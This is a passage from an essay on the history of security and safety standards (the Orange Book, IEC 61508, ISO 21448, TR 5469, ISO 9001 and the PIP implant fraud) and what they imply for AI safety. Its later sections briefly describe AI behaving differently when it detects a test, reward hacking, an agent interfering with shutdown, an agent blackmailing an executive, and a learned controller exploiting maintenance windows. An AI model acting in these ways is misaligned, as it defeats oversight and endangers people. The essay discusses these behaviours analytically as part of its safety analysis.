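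The drafters had already argued about the basic structure. Anne-Marie Claybrook of MITRE proposed that makers choose from lists of requirements to suit each use. Schell wanted a short scale of fixed grades instead. He had years of experience with military purchasing, and argued that procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare competing technical ideas. Schell won, and the final version had seven classes. The last column of this table gives the drafters' examples from 1982.

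| Class | Main requirement | Expected example |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for systems that failed to reach a higher class | None |
| C1 | Users log in and can control access to their files | Unix |
| C2 | Records of each user's security-related actions | Add-on packages for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Classification labels and mandatory access rules | Honeywell's GCOS |
| B2 | Mandatory rules throughout, a formal security model, a search for covert channels | Multics |
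| B3 | A reference monitor small enough to analyse and test | A redesign of Multics that was never finished |
| A1 | The same features as B3, with formal analysis showing that the design fits the model | SCOMP, a Honeywell communications processor |

Multics was a time-sharing system that MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric had designed with security in mind.

The Orange Book's rating scale was easy to use, but it mostly measured how well a system kept secrets. A system could move from C2 to B1 only by adding secrecy labels. A maker who instead added excellent protection against false entries would get no higher rating.

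Even A1 did not require proof that the code was correct. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate that a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day. Digital Equipment Corporation built a system for its VAX computers that aimed for A1, and the system's core had almost 50,000 statements. At that rate, verifying the core would have taken one person roughly 33 to 100 years. The drafters had planned a class A2 for verified code, but removed it in January 1983 because nobody could yet meet it.

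### Slow evaluations and unwritten intentions

The government evaluated products free of charge, but makers paid to design and document them. Lipner gives no average price or duration for an evaluation, but he describes what makers spent money on. The Orange Book required little design documentation at C2 and B1. By the mid-1980s evaluators wanted much more, saying they couldn't understand the systems without it. Makers added staff or hired contractors to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but were useless to their own developers.

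In a 1991 speech reprinted in *RISKS DIGEST 12.46*, Lipner complained that by the time the centre finished evaluating a version, the maker was probably already shipping the next one. Evaluators also kept adding interpretations of the text, which the makers called "criteria creep". Lipner was then a manager at Digital and openly gave a maker's view, but Schaefer, from the government's side, uses the same phrase. According to Schaefer, a single interpretation could take weeks, months or years, and some makers gave up because their hardware became obsolete while they waited.

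Systems in the highest classes took longest to develop and evaluate. Blacker, a set of devices that protected a military network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Digital began planning its secure VAX system in 1981 and was testing it with outside users by late 1989. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled it in 1990 because too few customers wanted it. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of its original SCOMP systems. Lipner's yearly figures add up to 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, only 15 of them at B2 or above.

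Schaefer's memoir acknowledges a gap between what the drafters meant and what they wrote. They had worked on the same problems for years and thought their terms were clear, but when evaluators later asked individual drafters what a phrase meant, the answers often differed. The drafters also believed that some requirements mattered much more than others, but this seemed so obvious that they never wrote it down, so evaluators treated all the requirements alike. Two systems that were expected to be examples of A1 would have received a D, despite their strong designs, because they could not distinguish between several people sharing one virtual machine.

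The drafters had used IBM's add-on package RACF as an example of C2, but it received only a C1 rating. Schaefer attributes this to customers being able to switch off its records of user activity. Lipner recalls that discussion centred on its failure to keep data from deleted files out of new ones. The two insiders' different recollections suggest that the requirements may have been unclear.

Schell had designed the ladder of ratings for procurement officers, but the drafters never asked any experienced ones to review it. One officer refused to let the Air Force ask for a B2 system because only Multics had that rating, which made the requirement anticompetitive. Other customers demanded A1 where B1 would have been enough. The centre had expected manufacturers to start at C2 and move up to higher ratings. By the late 1980s it was promoting the slogan "C2 by '92", and the government was requiring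 C2 for systems that handled national security information.

### A reply from accounting

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published the best-known reply to the Orange Book, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, in 1987. They argued that businesses worry most about fraud and error, and that the Orange Book's controls were not enough to prevent them. They based their alternative on two old bookkeeping practices.

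The first is the well-formed transaction. Users may change important data only through programs that an authorised person has certified to keep the data consistent. In the shell ledger, the clerk could not type over a number, but could run a program to issue 40 shells. The program would reduce the stock from 400 to 360, raise the number issued from 100 to 140, and record who ran it. The two figures would still add up to the 500 shells received. A separate program would check that sum regularly, and would detect if someone had changed the original 400 to 40, because 40 and 100 add up to only 140.

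Accounts can balance and still be false, for instance if someone records shells as issued when they are still in the depot. The second habit, separation of duties, deals with this by dividing a job among several people. One person orders goods, another records their arrival and a third approves the payment, so fraud requires at least two of them to cooperate. Clark and Wilson applied the same principle to software by barring the person who certifies a program from running it on the data. Their system therefore has to check a user, a program and a set of data together, whereas Bell and LaPadula's mandatory rules compare only two security levels.

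The centre took the criticism seriously enough to help sponsor a workshop in October 1987, but it did not add integrity to the Orange Book. The workshop's proceedings appear in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

In 1991 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, criticised the omission in its report *Computers at Risk*. The chapter *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) points out that a system built to Clark and Wilson's design might not qualify for a rating, and that a system that qualified in the usual way would get no credit for also having their controls. The centre had not evaluated the networking software of any computer it had rated by then, although many of their buyers would connect them to networks. An appendix, *The Orange Book* (1991), adds that the criteria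 supported separation of duties and individual accountability only weakly.

The Orange Book did offer some protection against alteration. Class C1 was meant to let users keep others from accidentally reading or destroying their data, and Lipner said in his 1991 speech that C2 controls could enforce a degree of integrity. These controls limit who can write to a file but don't check whether what they write is true.

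### What the drafters already knew

Clark and Wilson were not the first to model integrity. Kenneth Biba had done so at MITRE in the 1970s, also for the Air Force, in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). His best-known version reverses Bell and LaPadula's rules. It gives subjects and objects a level of trustworthiness, I, instead of secrecy:

- No read down: s may read o only if I(o) ≥ I(s).
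- No write up: s may write to o only if I(s) ≥ I(o).

If a program s reads file a and writes to file b, Biba's rules require that I(b) ≤ I(s) ≤ I(a), where I is the integrity level, so unreliable data can't contaminate reliable data. If the ledger has integrity level 2 and the clerk has level 1, the system refuses the clerk's change. The clerk's secrecy level no longer matters, because a system can keep secrecy and integrity labels separately and apply both sets of rules. Biba's rules would not stop a dishonest manager with a high integrity level, the sort of person Clark and Wilson had in mind.

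Nibaldi and Tasker also worked at MITRE, and others in the drafters' circle had thought about the missing hazards too. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe an operating system design, begun in 1973 at the research institute SRI, that combined a secrecy model with a similar one for integrity. A 1978 panel on assessing computer security, whose members included Tasker, listed "system integrity" and denial of service (attacks that stop a system from working). Nibaldi's 1979 report spent nearly a page on denial of service. Schaefer writes that banks of the 1970s worried far more about altered transactions than about leaks. Neither he nor Lipner describes a debate among the drafters about leaving integrity out, but the drafters very likely knew about the issue.

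The drafters knew about availability, because they had to defend leaving it out. When the centre wanted to make the Orange Book an official Defense Department standard, which it became in December 1985, officials from other agencies asked why it had no explicit requirements against denial of service. Schaefer's two reasons are that methods for keeping systems running were still largely a research topic and that the popular ones generally opened covert channels. The second reason shows the drafters' priorities, because they counted a possible leak as an argument against making the system more reliable.

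The lack of a measure is a weaker excuse for leaving out integrity. The centre told the National Research Council's committee that it was too early to add Clark and Wilson's kind of integrity because no formal models of it existed. The committee replied that the Orange Book did not require a formal model below B2, and that most rated systems in commercial use were below that class. Biba's integrity model was also as mathematical as Bell and LaPadula's. A better defence would be that Biba's model was hard to apply, because the military had long-standing rules for deciding whether a document was Secret but no comparable system for deciding how trustworthy it was.

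There is also little sign that employers wanted the gap in integrity requirements. Computer makers lobbied over the drafts to get the best possible ratings for their products, but neither history records any maker opposing such requirements. Some might have welcomed a rating that appealed to banks.

The military customer's needs determined the centre's priorities. For more than ten years the Defense Department had paid for research mainly on how people with different clearances could share a computer. The Air Force led this work until its funding collapsed in 1976, and then ARPA, the department's research agency, kept it going. The centre's official mandate was broad enough to include integrity, because the centre was supposed to encourage makers to sell trusted systems widely. Lipner also recalled in 1991 that its founders believed commercial and military users had common needs.

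Lipner's career supports this explanation. He worked on secrecy for the Air Force at MITRE, then moved to Digital, a commercial computer maker. In 1982, while the centre was drafting the Orange Book, he published *Non-Discretionary Controls for Commercial Applications*, which showed how a company could use Biba's integrity labels alongside secrecy labels. His training had not changed, but he covered the missing hazard once he was writing for a different customer. He is only one person, though, and was more a reviewer of the Orange Book than an author.

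The drafters' training still influenced how they approached security. They trusted formal models and proofs, so they looked for properties they could state mathematically. Many of them did not see an accountant's checks on stock and invoices as computer security until someone from an accounting firm helped write a paper about such checks. They were most exact where their own methods worked best, like the fire engineers who wrote precise rules for staircases.

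This preference did not always suit even the military. The Naval Research Laboratory tried to apply the Bell-LaPadula rules to a military message system and found the result almost unusable. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, partly because it led researchers to work on features that customers never used. He gives it some credit for making companies take security seriously and for starting government evaluation of commercial products.

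### What replaced it

France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain circulated a draft of joint criteria, the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria*, in 1990. They did so partly because the American criteria were narrow and the American centre would evaluate only American products. The European drafters separated what a system does from how confident an evaluator can be that it works. They kept five levels of function that roughly matched the Orange Book's, and added others for integrity, availability and the security of data in transit.

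The European criteria filled much of this gap on paper, because their drafters were writing for a wider set of customers and included two hazards that the Americans had called research topics. The National Research Council still complained that a product could only meet or miss the new integrity requirement, whereas the levels based on the Orange Book rose in five steps. The European criteria soon overtook the American ones. Richard Smith of the company Secure Computing counted 242 products evaluated in the United States, Britain and Australia between 1984 and 1999, and found that the European criteria accounted for 70 per cent of the evaluations completed in 1999.

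The two sides then merged their work. NIST's *Common Criteria* (1998) describes a five-year project by agencies in six countries to write one international standard, ISO/IEC 15408. Customers or makers can now write a "protection profile", which lists the security requirements for a type of product, and evaluators test products against it. This is close to the menu that Claybrook had proposed and Schell had rejected. Schaefer dislikes this approach because he thinks even sophisticated buyers will struggle to compare so many slightly different lists.

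The new system allows for integrity and availability requirements but does not impose them on every product. Much now depends on who writes the profile and what that person thinks to ask for. Later standards for managing information security in organisations name confidentiality, integrity and availability together, as do many security controls for AI.

Wider coverage did not by itself make products safer. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software and, according to Lipner, found that evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. In 2014 the American branch of the Common Criteria scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the original purpose of the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and it limited itself to narrow tests of particular features.

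## Functional safety: equipment that fails and software that learns

While the Orange Book's drafters worked on protecting secrets, control engineers in refineries and chemical plants were deciding whether to let computers control emergency valves. Their field, functional safety, deals with control equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm. Its central standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in parts between 1998 and 2000, with a second edition in 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date of the third.

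### Valves, trips and computers

Refineries had long used computers to run their processes, but they left protection to relief valves and electrical relays. Brazendale (1995) explains in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* that engineers doubted whether computers were reliable enough. Brazendale worked for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, which issued a booklet on industrial microprocessors in 1981 and fuller guidelines in 1987. Readers of the guidelines wanted a general standard. American and German engineers were writing similar documents for the process industries.

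Ron Bell of HSE's electrical and control systems unit chaired the IEC's working group on functional safety, according to *Bell, Ron* in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of safety at work. So at least some of the leading drafters were engineers employed to prevent industrial accidents rather than to sell control equipment. The working group's parent committee covered industrial measurement, control and automation.

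The standard is built around the safety function, an action that protects people from a particular hazardous event. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), which describes a draft from the 1990s, gives the example of a valve that opens and lets water into a vessel when the temperature inside reaches a set value. The function brings the plant to a safe state, in which the event can't happen, and the designer has to write down what that state is.

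Engineers usually keep the protection system separate from the computer that runs the process. Suppose the computer loses control of the temperature once in ten years, the lowest failure rate a designer could claim for an ordinary control system under the 1995 draft. If the protection system fails one in every hundred of those times, the vessel overheats about once in a thousand years (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year). Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the systems fail independently, so the draft had detailed rules against shared parts and other common causes of failure.

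The drafters recognised two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures happen when parts wear out. Engineers can't predict when a given part will fail, but they can estimate failure rates from past records. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, software, installation or maintenance, and recur whenever the same circumstances arise. This second category is very broad because, by definition, it includes every failure that isn't a random hardware failure.

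HSE had good reason to worry about systematic failures. Its staff analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and found that 60 per cent of the failures were present before the systems went into use. Brazendale attributes most of these to inadequate specifications, and adds that testing at the end will not find a mistake in the specification itself. He concedes that 34 incidents are too few to be statistically significant.

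### Thirty million hours

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which set how reliably a safety function must work. The table gives the limits for functions that operate continuously. Functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, have a separate scale. The last two columns follow a calculation in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

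| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it, at 95 per cent confidence | The same in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

Take SIL 3, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. If a device fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). A device exactly at the limit, with λ = 10⁻⁷, could still run for a long time by luck. To be 95 per cent confident that the device is better than this, the maker must test until such luck would happen only one time in twenty:

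e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = 3.0 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

A year has 8,760 hours, so one device would need about 3,400 years. A thousand identical devices running at the same time could finish in about three and a half years. If one of them fails during the test, the required total rises from about 30 million hours to about 47 million.

Ladkin, who had worked on standards committees, and Littlewood find it odd that a safety integrity level (SIL) sets a reliability target but IEC 61508 doesn't require anyone to show that the software meets it. The drafters relied largely on recommending development methods instead, for a practical reason. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) had already concluded that statistically testing such software would take far too long.

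Even thirty million hours without a failure would be little evidence that a learned system is safe, because its errors are systematic. A driverless forklift truck whose camera software fails to recognise a person carrying a large mirror could run that long without an accident in a warehouse where nobody carries mirrors. The same truck would fail once a day in a furniture factory where someone crosses its path with a mirror daily. Testing more trucks doesn't solve this, because they all run the same software and would all miss the same person, whereas valves wear out at different times.

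For this reason Ladkin and Littlewood insist that past figures apply only if future inputs have an identical distribution, not merely a similar one. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, which a certain combination of inputs switches on. The maker's records contain no such combination, so the software looks perfect. But a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, and the software stops doing its job. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

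The calculation also assumes that each run starts afresh. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a client who has logged about a hundred million failure-free hours on an operating system. Because the system keeps information in memory, a single run lasts from start-up to shutdown and includes every input in between. That sequence of inputs will almost certainly never occur again, so the hours are very weak evidence of reliability. An AI agent that remembers its earlier work is much more like this operating system than like a valve. Retraining the agent also produces a different program, so the count of failure-free hours has to start again.

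The problem is even worse when a model can recognise that people are testing it, because it can then respond to signs of a test, which are present in every hour of the maker's records but almost never in ordinary use.

### Harm when nothing has broken

Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher at MIT, has argued for decades that engineers pay too much attention to failing components. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she retells an accident at a chemical reactor that the safety engineer Trevor Kletz had described. A computer controlled the catalyst and the cooling water. Its programmers had instructions to make it leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant. A sensor detected low oil in a gearbox when the computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water, so the computer held the water at a low flow. The reactor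 overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

The computer did what its specification required. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, and that making each part more reliable may not improve it. Her analysis method, STPA, starts with the commands a controller can give. For each one, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller gives the command, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. An analyst who asked these questions about "hold the water flow steady" might well have thought of the minutes after adding catalyst.

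A functional-safety engineer can reply that IEC 61508 already covers this. The instruction to freeze the controls was a mistake in the specification, so the accident was a systematic failure, the kind that HSE found most often in its 34 incidents. This is why the drafters required a hazard analysis of the whole plant. A relief valve also opened and let out the pressure, as a separate layer of protection should. Leveson's method, moreover, doesn't estimate how often the valve will stick.

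The reply is right about the definition, but it doesn't fully answer Leveson. Calling the mistake a systematic failure doesn't help anyone find it beforehand. Many traditional techniques start by supposing that a given part fails, so an analyst who uses them may never consider what could go wrong when every part works.

Car engineers reached a similar conclusion when they began to automate braking and steering. ISO 26262, which adapted IEC 61508 to road vehicles in 2011, deals with malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. But a camera with no fault can still fail to distinguish a pale lorry from the sky. ISO's provisional specification for such cases, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), left faults to ISO 26262. The full standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by an insufficient specification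 or by equipment that isn't broken but doesn't perform well enough.

Under ISO 21448, developers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then try to make the known hazardous situations safe and to discover as many of the unknown ones as they can. The standard's guidance includes an example of Leveson's STPA, so her criticism did reach the profession. The drafters excluded deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which ISO calls "feature abuse". A second edition was at the working draft stage in July 2026. A companion specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers vehicle AI that performs poorly or malfunctions.

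### AI inside a safety function

The drafters of IEC 61508 were wary of AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) points to entries in the standard's software tables that do not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and test. The main entry covers only the use of AI to correct faults, but the paper treats it as a more general warning. It finds similar restrictions in standards for railways, machinery, nuclear power and aircraft. ISO 26262 was the exception because it didn't mention AI.

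In January 2024, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, set out how engineers might use AI in or around a safety function. It is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

The report sorts AI by how engineers use it and by how well they can check it. In Class I, existing safety standards are enough. In Class II, engineers can fill the gaps with extra methods. Class III is for technology that no known method can make safe enough. Neural networks fall into Class II or III.

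| Usage level | Role of the AI | Is Class III technology acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety-related system, for example deciding when to stop a machine | No adequate method known |
| B | Helps engineers to develop that system | No adequate method known |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | No adequate method known |
| D | Sits outside, with enough separation that it can't affect the safety function | Yes, with existing methods |

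Systems that keep learning while in use are acceptable only at Level D, partly because engineers can't correct a trained model one error at a time. In ordinary safety software, each protective measure has its own code, which engineers can test separately. With a neural network, adding training data for one hazard may weaken the protection against another.

Engineers are already using the scheme. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and displays the result to operators. Its designers assigned the AI to Level D and left emergency shutdown to conventional equipment. A bad prediction can't block the shutdown, although it might mislead an operator.

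TR 5469 also describes several ways to contain AI that engineers don't fully trust. A monitor can switch to a simpler controller, or cut the power, when the AI behaves strangely. A conventional supervisor can confine the AI's commands to a safe range. Engineers can also let several models vote, but Butler and Finelli had shown that it is risky to assume separately written programs fail independently. TR 5469 also urges caution about human supervisors, giving the example of a driver who gets annoyed at an automated car's slow speed and takes over without having noticed the black ice.

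A successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn this advice into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint group is writing it, with AI experts from SC 42, the international AI committee, and functional-safety experts from the committee behind IEC 61508. ISO/IEC registered the part on requirements in May 2024. According to the ISO/IEC project listing, comments on a committee draft of the part with worked examples closed on 11 April 2026, so the series was still in development then.

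### Where the likeness ends

An alignment failure, in which a system pursues something its makers or users did not intend, also does harm without any part breaking. Under IEC 61508, it would count as a systematic failure. ISO 21448's phrase "insufficiencies of specification" describes many of these cases fairly well, since the makers rewarded something other than what they wanted.

TR 5469 includes reward hacking by name. In its example, a camera system rewarded for detecting people learns to follow the same people around and misses dangers elsewhere. The suggested remedies include an independent system that checks whether the first one has really earned its reward. The next entry concerns AI that learns by trying random actions while connected to a dangerous process. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by the machine-learning researchers Amodei, Olah and colleagues, had popularised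 both ideas, so the committee's AI specialists may have brought them in. This would support the view that a new profession adds new hazards to the list, though by 2024 other engineers could have read about them too.

Functional safety can also protect people without anyone knowing why the software went wrong, an advantage that alignment researchers might wish they had. A limiter that keeps a robot arm below a certain speed works equally well whether the software has misread a sensor or has learned that speed earns rewards. For a machine that can do harm only through a few motors, this kind of limit may be the best protection available.

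But the limiter's designer has to know which event to prevent. IEC 61508 defines a safety function "in respect of a specific hazardous event", such as an overheating vessel. An agent with access to a company's email could do harm in more ways than anyone can list. TR 5469 recognises part of this problem, warning that a vague specification can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety.

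The designer also needs a safe state. Process engineers rely on one so heavily that a table in the 1995 draft allows designs that would shut a plant down by mistake every year or two. Stopping a software agent halfway through a set of payments or a database repair could make things worse, as freezing the controls did at Kletz's reactor. The agent may also interfere with the stop, as o3 did in Palisade's tests. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how often agents take unsafe actions and whether people can interrupt them, as possible evidence for functional-safety analysis. Such measurements would be useful as long as the agent can't tell it is being tested.

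The most serious difference is that a learned controller's failures may depend on the state of the protection system. The multiplication that gave one overheated vessel in a thousand years is valid only if the two are independent. Suppose the controller earns more reward by running the vessel hot, and learns that it can do so whenever the protection is off for maintenance. If all its failures happen during maintenance, the protection prevents none of them, and the vessel overheats once in ten years instead of once in a thousand, even though each system's own failure rate could be the same as before.

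Employers' interests don't explain this gap very well, since regulators' engineers did much of the early work and manufacturers had no obvious reason to want it. The mandate explains more, because TR 5469 takes its definition of harm from IEC 61508, which covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. An agent that blackmails an executive is mostly outside that definition, regardless of what the drafters knew about AI. The state of the science matters too, because the drafters openly created a class for technology they had no method to make safe. Their training shows most clearly in the remedy they chose for that class, which was to keep the AI away from the safety function and rely on conventional equipment for protection.

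## Quality management: from ISO 9001 to ISO/IEC 42001

Functional-safety engineers consider how a machine could hurt someone, while quality managers check that an organisation works in an orderly way, with written procedures, trained staff and a record of mistakes. Quality managers' best-known standard, ISO 9001, is a management-system standard, which means it sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, not for how its product behaves. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to organisations that develop or use AI.

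### From ammunition to certificates

Military buyers used to inspect what their suppliers delivered. This works badly for ammunition, because the only complete test of a shell is to fire it. In 1959 the US Department of Defense issued MIL-Q-9858, which required contractors to run a documented quality programme that government staff could examine. NATO adopted similar requirements in 1968, and Britain's Ministry of Defence followed in the early 1970s. BSI published a version for civilian industry, BS 5750, in 1979. ISO drew heavily on it for the ISO 9000 series of 1987, which included ISO 9001.

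Civilian companies also liked the idea because one certificate from an independent body could replace many customer inspections. A factory with fifty customers might otherwise receive fifty teams of inspectors, each with a different checklist.

A company that wants a certificate first writes down how it works. An auditor from a certification body reads the documents, then visits the company to compare them with what the staff do. For example, the auditor might pick a few purchase orders at random and check that each went to an approved supplier and that someone inspected the goods on arrival. An order that breaks the company's own rules is a nonconformity, and the company has to find the cause and correct it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter visits in between.

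ISO 9001 requires a company to identify what its customers and the law demand and to check its products against those demands. Critics are therefore a little unfair when they joke that a company could get a certificate for concrete life jackets, provided it made them all the same way. But the company does the checking, and the auditor usually looks at the evidence that it has done so instead of testing the product.

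### Industrial silicone in breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company founded in 1991, sold breast implants around the world. A European law of 1993 required a notified body, which is a government-approved certifier, to check PIP's quality system before the company could sell them in Europe. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification group, which approved the system in October 1997 and later renewed the approval three times. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also certified the design. PIP's design file named a silicone gel from the company NuSil.

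From October 2002, PIP filled many of the implants with an unauthorised gel, according to the criminal investigation summarised in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* describes the gel as a much cheaper industrial silicone. PIP mixed the two kinds of implant at random, so a woman could not find out which she had without an operation.

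TÜV's auditors checked PIP thirteen times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017) gives eight visits from 1998 to 2008, all announced in advance. PIP's employees hid the unauthorised gel when they learned an audit was coming.

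French health inspectors found the gel in March 2010, after reports of problems with the implants. By then PIP had sold nearly a million of them. The European Commission (2013) estimates that about 400,000 women worldwide received them. Many lived in Latin America. More than half of the 30,000 women affected in France had their implants removed, and 7,500 of those had had problems such as ruptures, leaking gel or inflammation. The medical harm is less clear than the fraud. PIP implants seem to have ruptured unusually often, but the EU's scientific committee found no reliable evidence that a ruptured PIP implant was more dangerous than a ruptured implant from another maker, as Building Better Healthcare reported.

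#### What the purchasing records showed

In 2004 PIP made about 20,000 implants of the certified type but bought no NuSil gel. If each implant held 300 grams, a plausible illustrative figure, that year's production needed about six tonnes of gel. Leftover stock might have supplied some of it, but purchases had already fallen sharply from 2002.

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP falsified invoices to make it look as if it had bought enough medical gel. According to the Cour de cassation, however, PIP deleted its purchases of unauthorised gel from the computer but did not change the NuSil figures. The French judges relied on the criminal investigation, so their version is probably more reliable. They also found that the auditors had checked the purchasing department at visits between November 2004 and February 2009, although the German court that referred a related case to Luxembourg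 had understood that TÜV never inspected business records.

If the French account is right, the auditors examined the department that held the evidence but did not check the gel it had bought against the implants the factory had made. Accountants routinely make this kind of comparison, and it is close to the stock check that Clark and Wilson borrowed from bookkeeping.

TÜV's lawyers argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because auditors would have had to pick out orders for one gel among many raw materials, including other NuSil products, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. The lawyers also cited the profession's own standards to explain why the auditors had not looked further. In their view, ISO 9001, ISO 13485 (its medical-device counterpart) and ISO 17021 (the standard for certification bodies) called only for periodic audits and samples unless the auditor had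 signs of a problem.

#### Ten years in court

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. German courts dismissed her claim, partly because they thought certification was meant to get products onto the market, not to protect patients. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that certification was meant to protect patients, but that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They did have a "duty to be alert", and had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

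This leaves a gap, because the evidence that would oblige an auditor to read the records may be found only in those records. French judges avoided this problem in 2023 by ruling that the missing purchases, in a department the auditors had already checked, were such evidence. The missing purchases should have led to a surprise visit, or at least a call to NuSil.

French courts took a long time to get there, and sometimes contradicted one another.

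| Date | Court | Finding on TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable to distributors and patients |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not at fault |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturned the 2015 ruling and ordered a new hearing |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in a separate case | Liable to 13,456 women |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | At fault, but the period of liability needed another hearing |

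After the 2015 ruling, hundreds of women faced repaying damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) gave each accepted claimant a provisional €3,000 for anxiety, about €40 million in all. It rejected claims from another 6,205 women whose papers did not show they had the certified model.

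In 2023, the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, care and vigilance. But it annulled part of the 2021 ruling because the appeal judges had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began, while also saying that the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The case went to Lyon to settle what TÜV owed. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 that a certifier can be liable for failing to make unannounced or specially prompted inspections.

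In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland still describes itself as a victim, pointing out that the criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of defrauding it. It also says its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, "not to test the final products". Both points are true, but 400,000 women could reasonably have taken a safety mark on an implant to mean that someone had checked the implant.

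A laboratory could have analysed the gel and an accountant could have checked the stock, so the state of the science does not explain this failure. Money is harder to rule out, because PIP chose and paid its certifier, and a stricter one might have lost the business. The mandate also mattered, because the law allowed surprise visits but did not require them. Notified bodies also had to presume that a quality system built to the relevant harmonised standards was adequate. When the auditors visited the purchasing department, they checked how it worked but not whether its figures made sense, and their training seems the best explanation for this.

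### What auditing a process can do

Process audits are good at finding ordinary carelessness. Suppose a twentieth of a company's inspection records have a missing signature or an out-of-date instrument. An auditor who picks n records at random finds at least one faulty record with this probability:

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of records are faulty, checking thirty gives a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty record, and checking sixty gives a 95 per cent chance. Few other methods find so many small problems with so little effort. But the calculation is useful only if faults in the work show up in the records. If staff prepare every record to look correct, an auditor could check ten thousand and find no faults.

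Audits also catch problems before there is a product to test. An auditor can notice that nobody is responsible for customer complaints, or that engineers change a design without telling the people who test it.

The measured benefits are mostly commercial. David Levine and Michael Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were more likely to survive than similar ones that did not, and their sales and employment grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Better-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, and matching can only partly correct for this.

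After the PIP scandal, European officials kept process audits but added checks on the product. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits and compare the quantities of critical raw materials and finished devices. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years. So quality auditors could include the missing checks once someone told them to, much as fire insurance engineers wrote good rules about stairs once assigned to do so.

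### A menu of security controls

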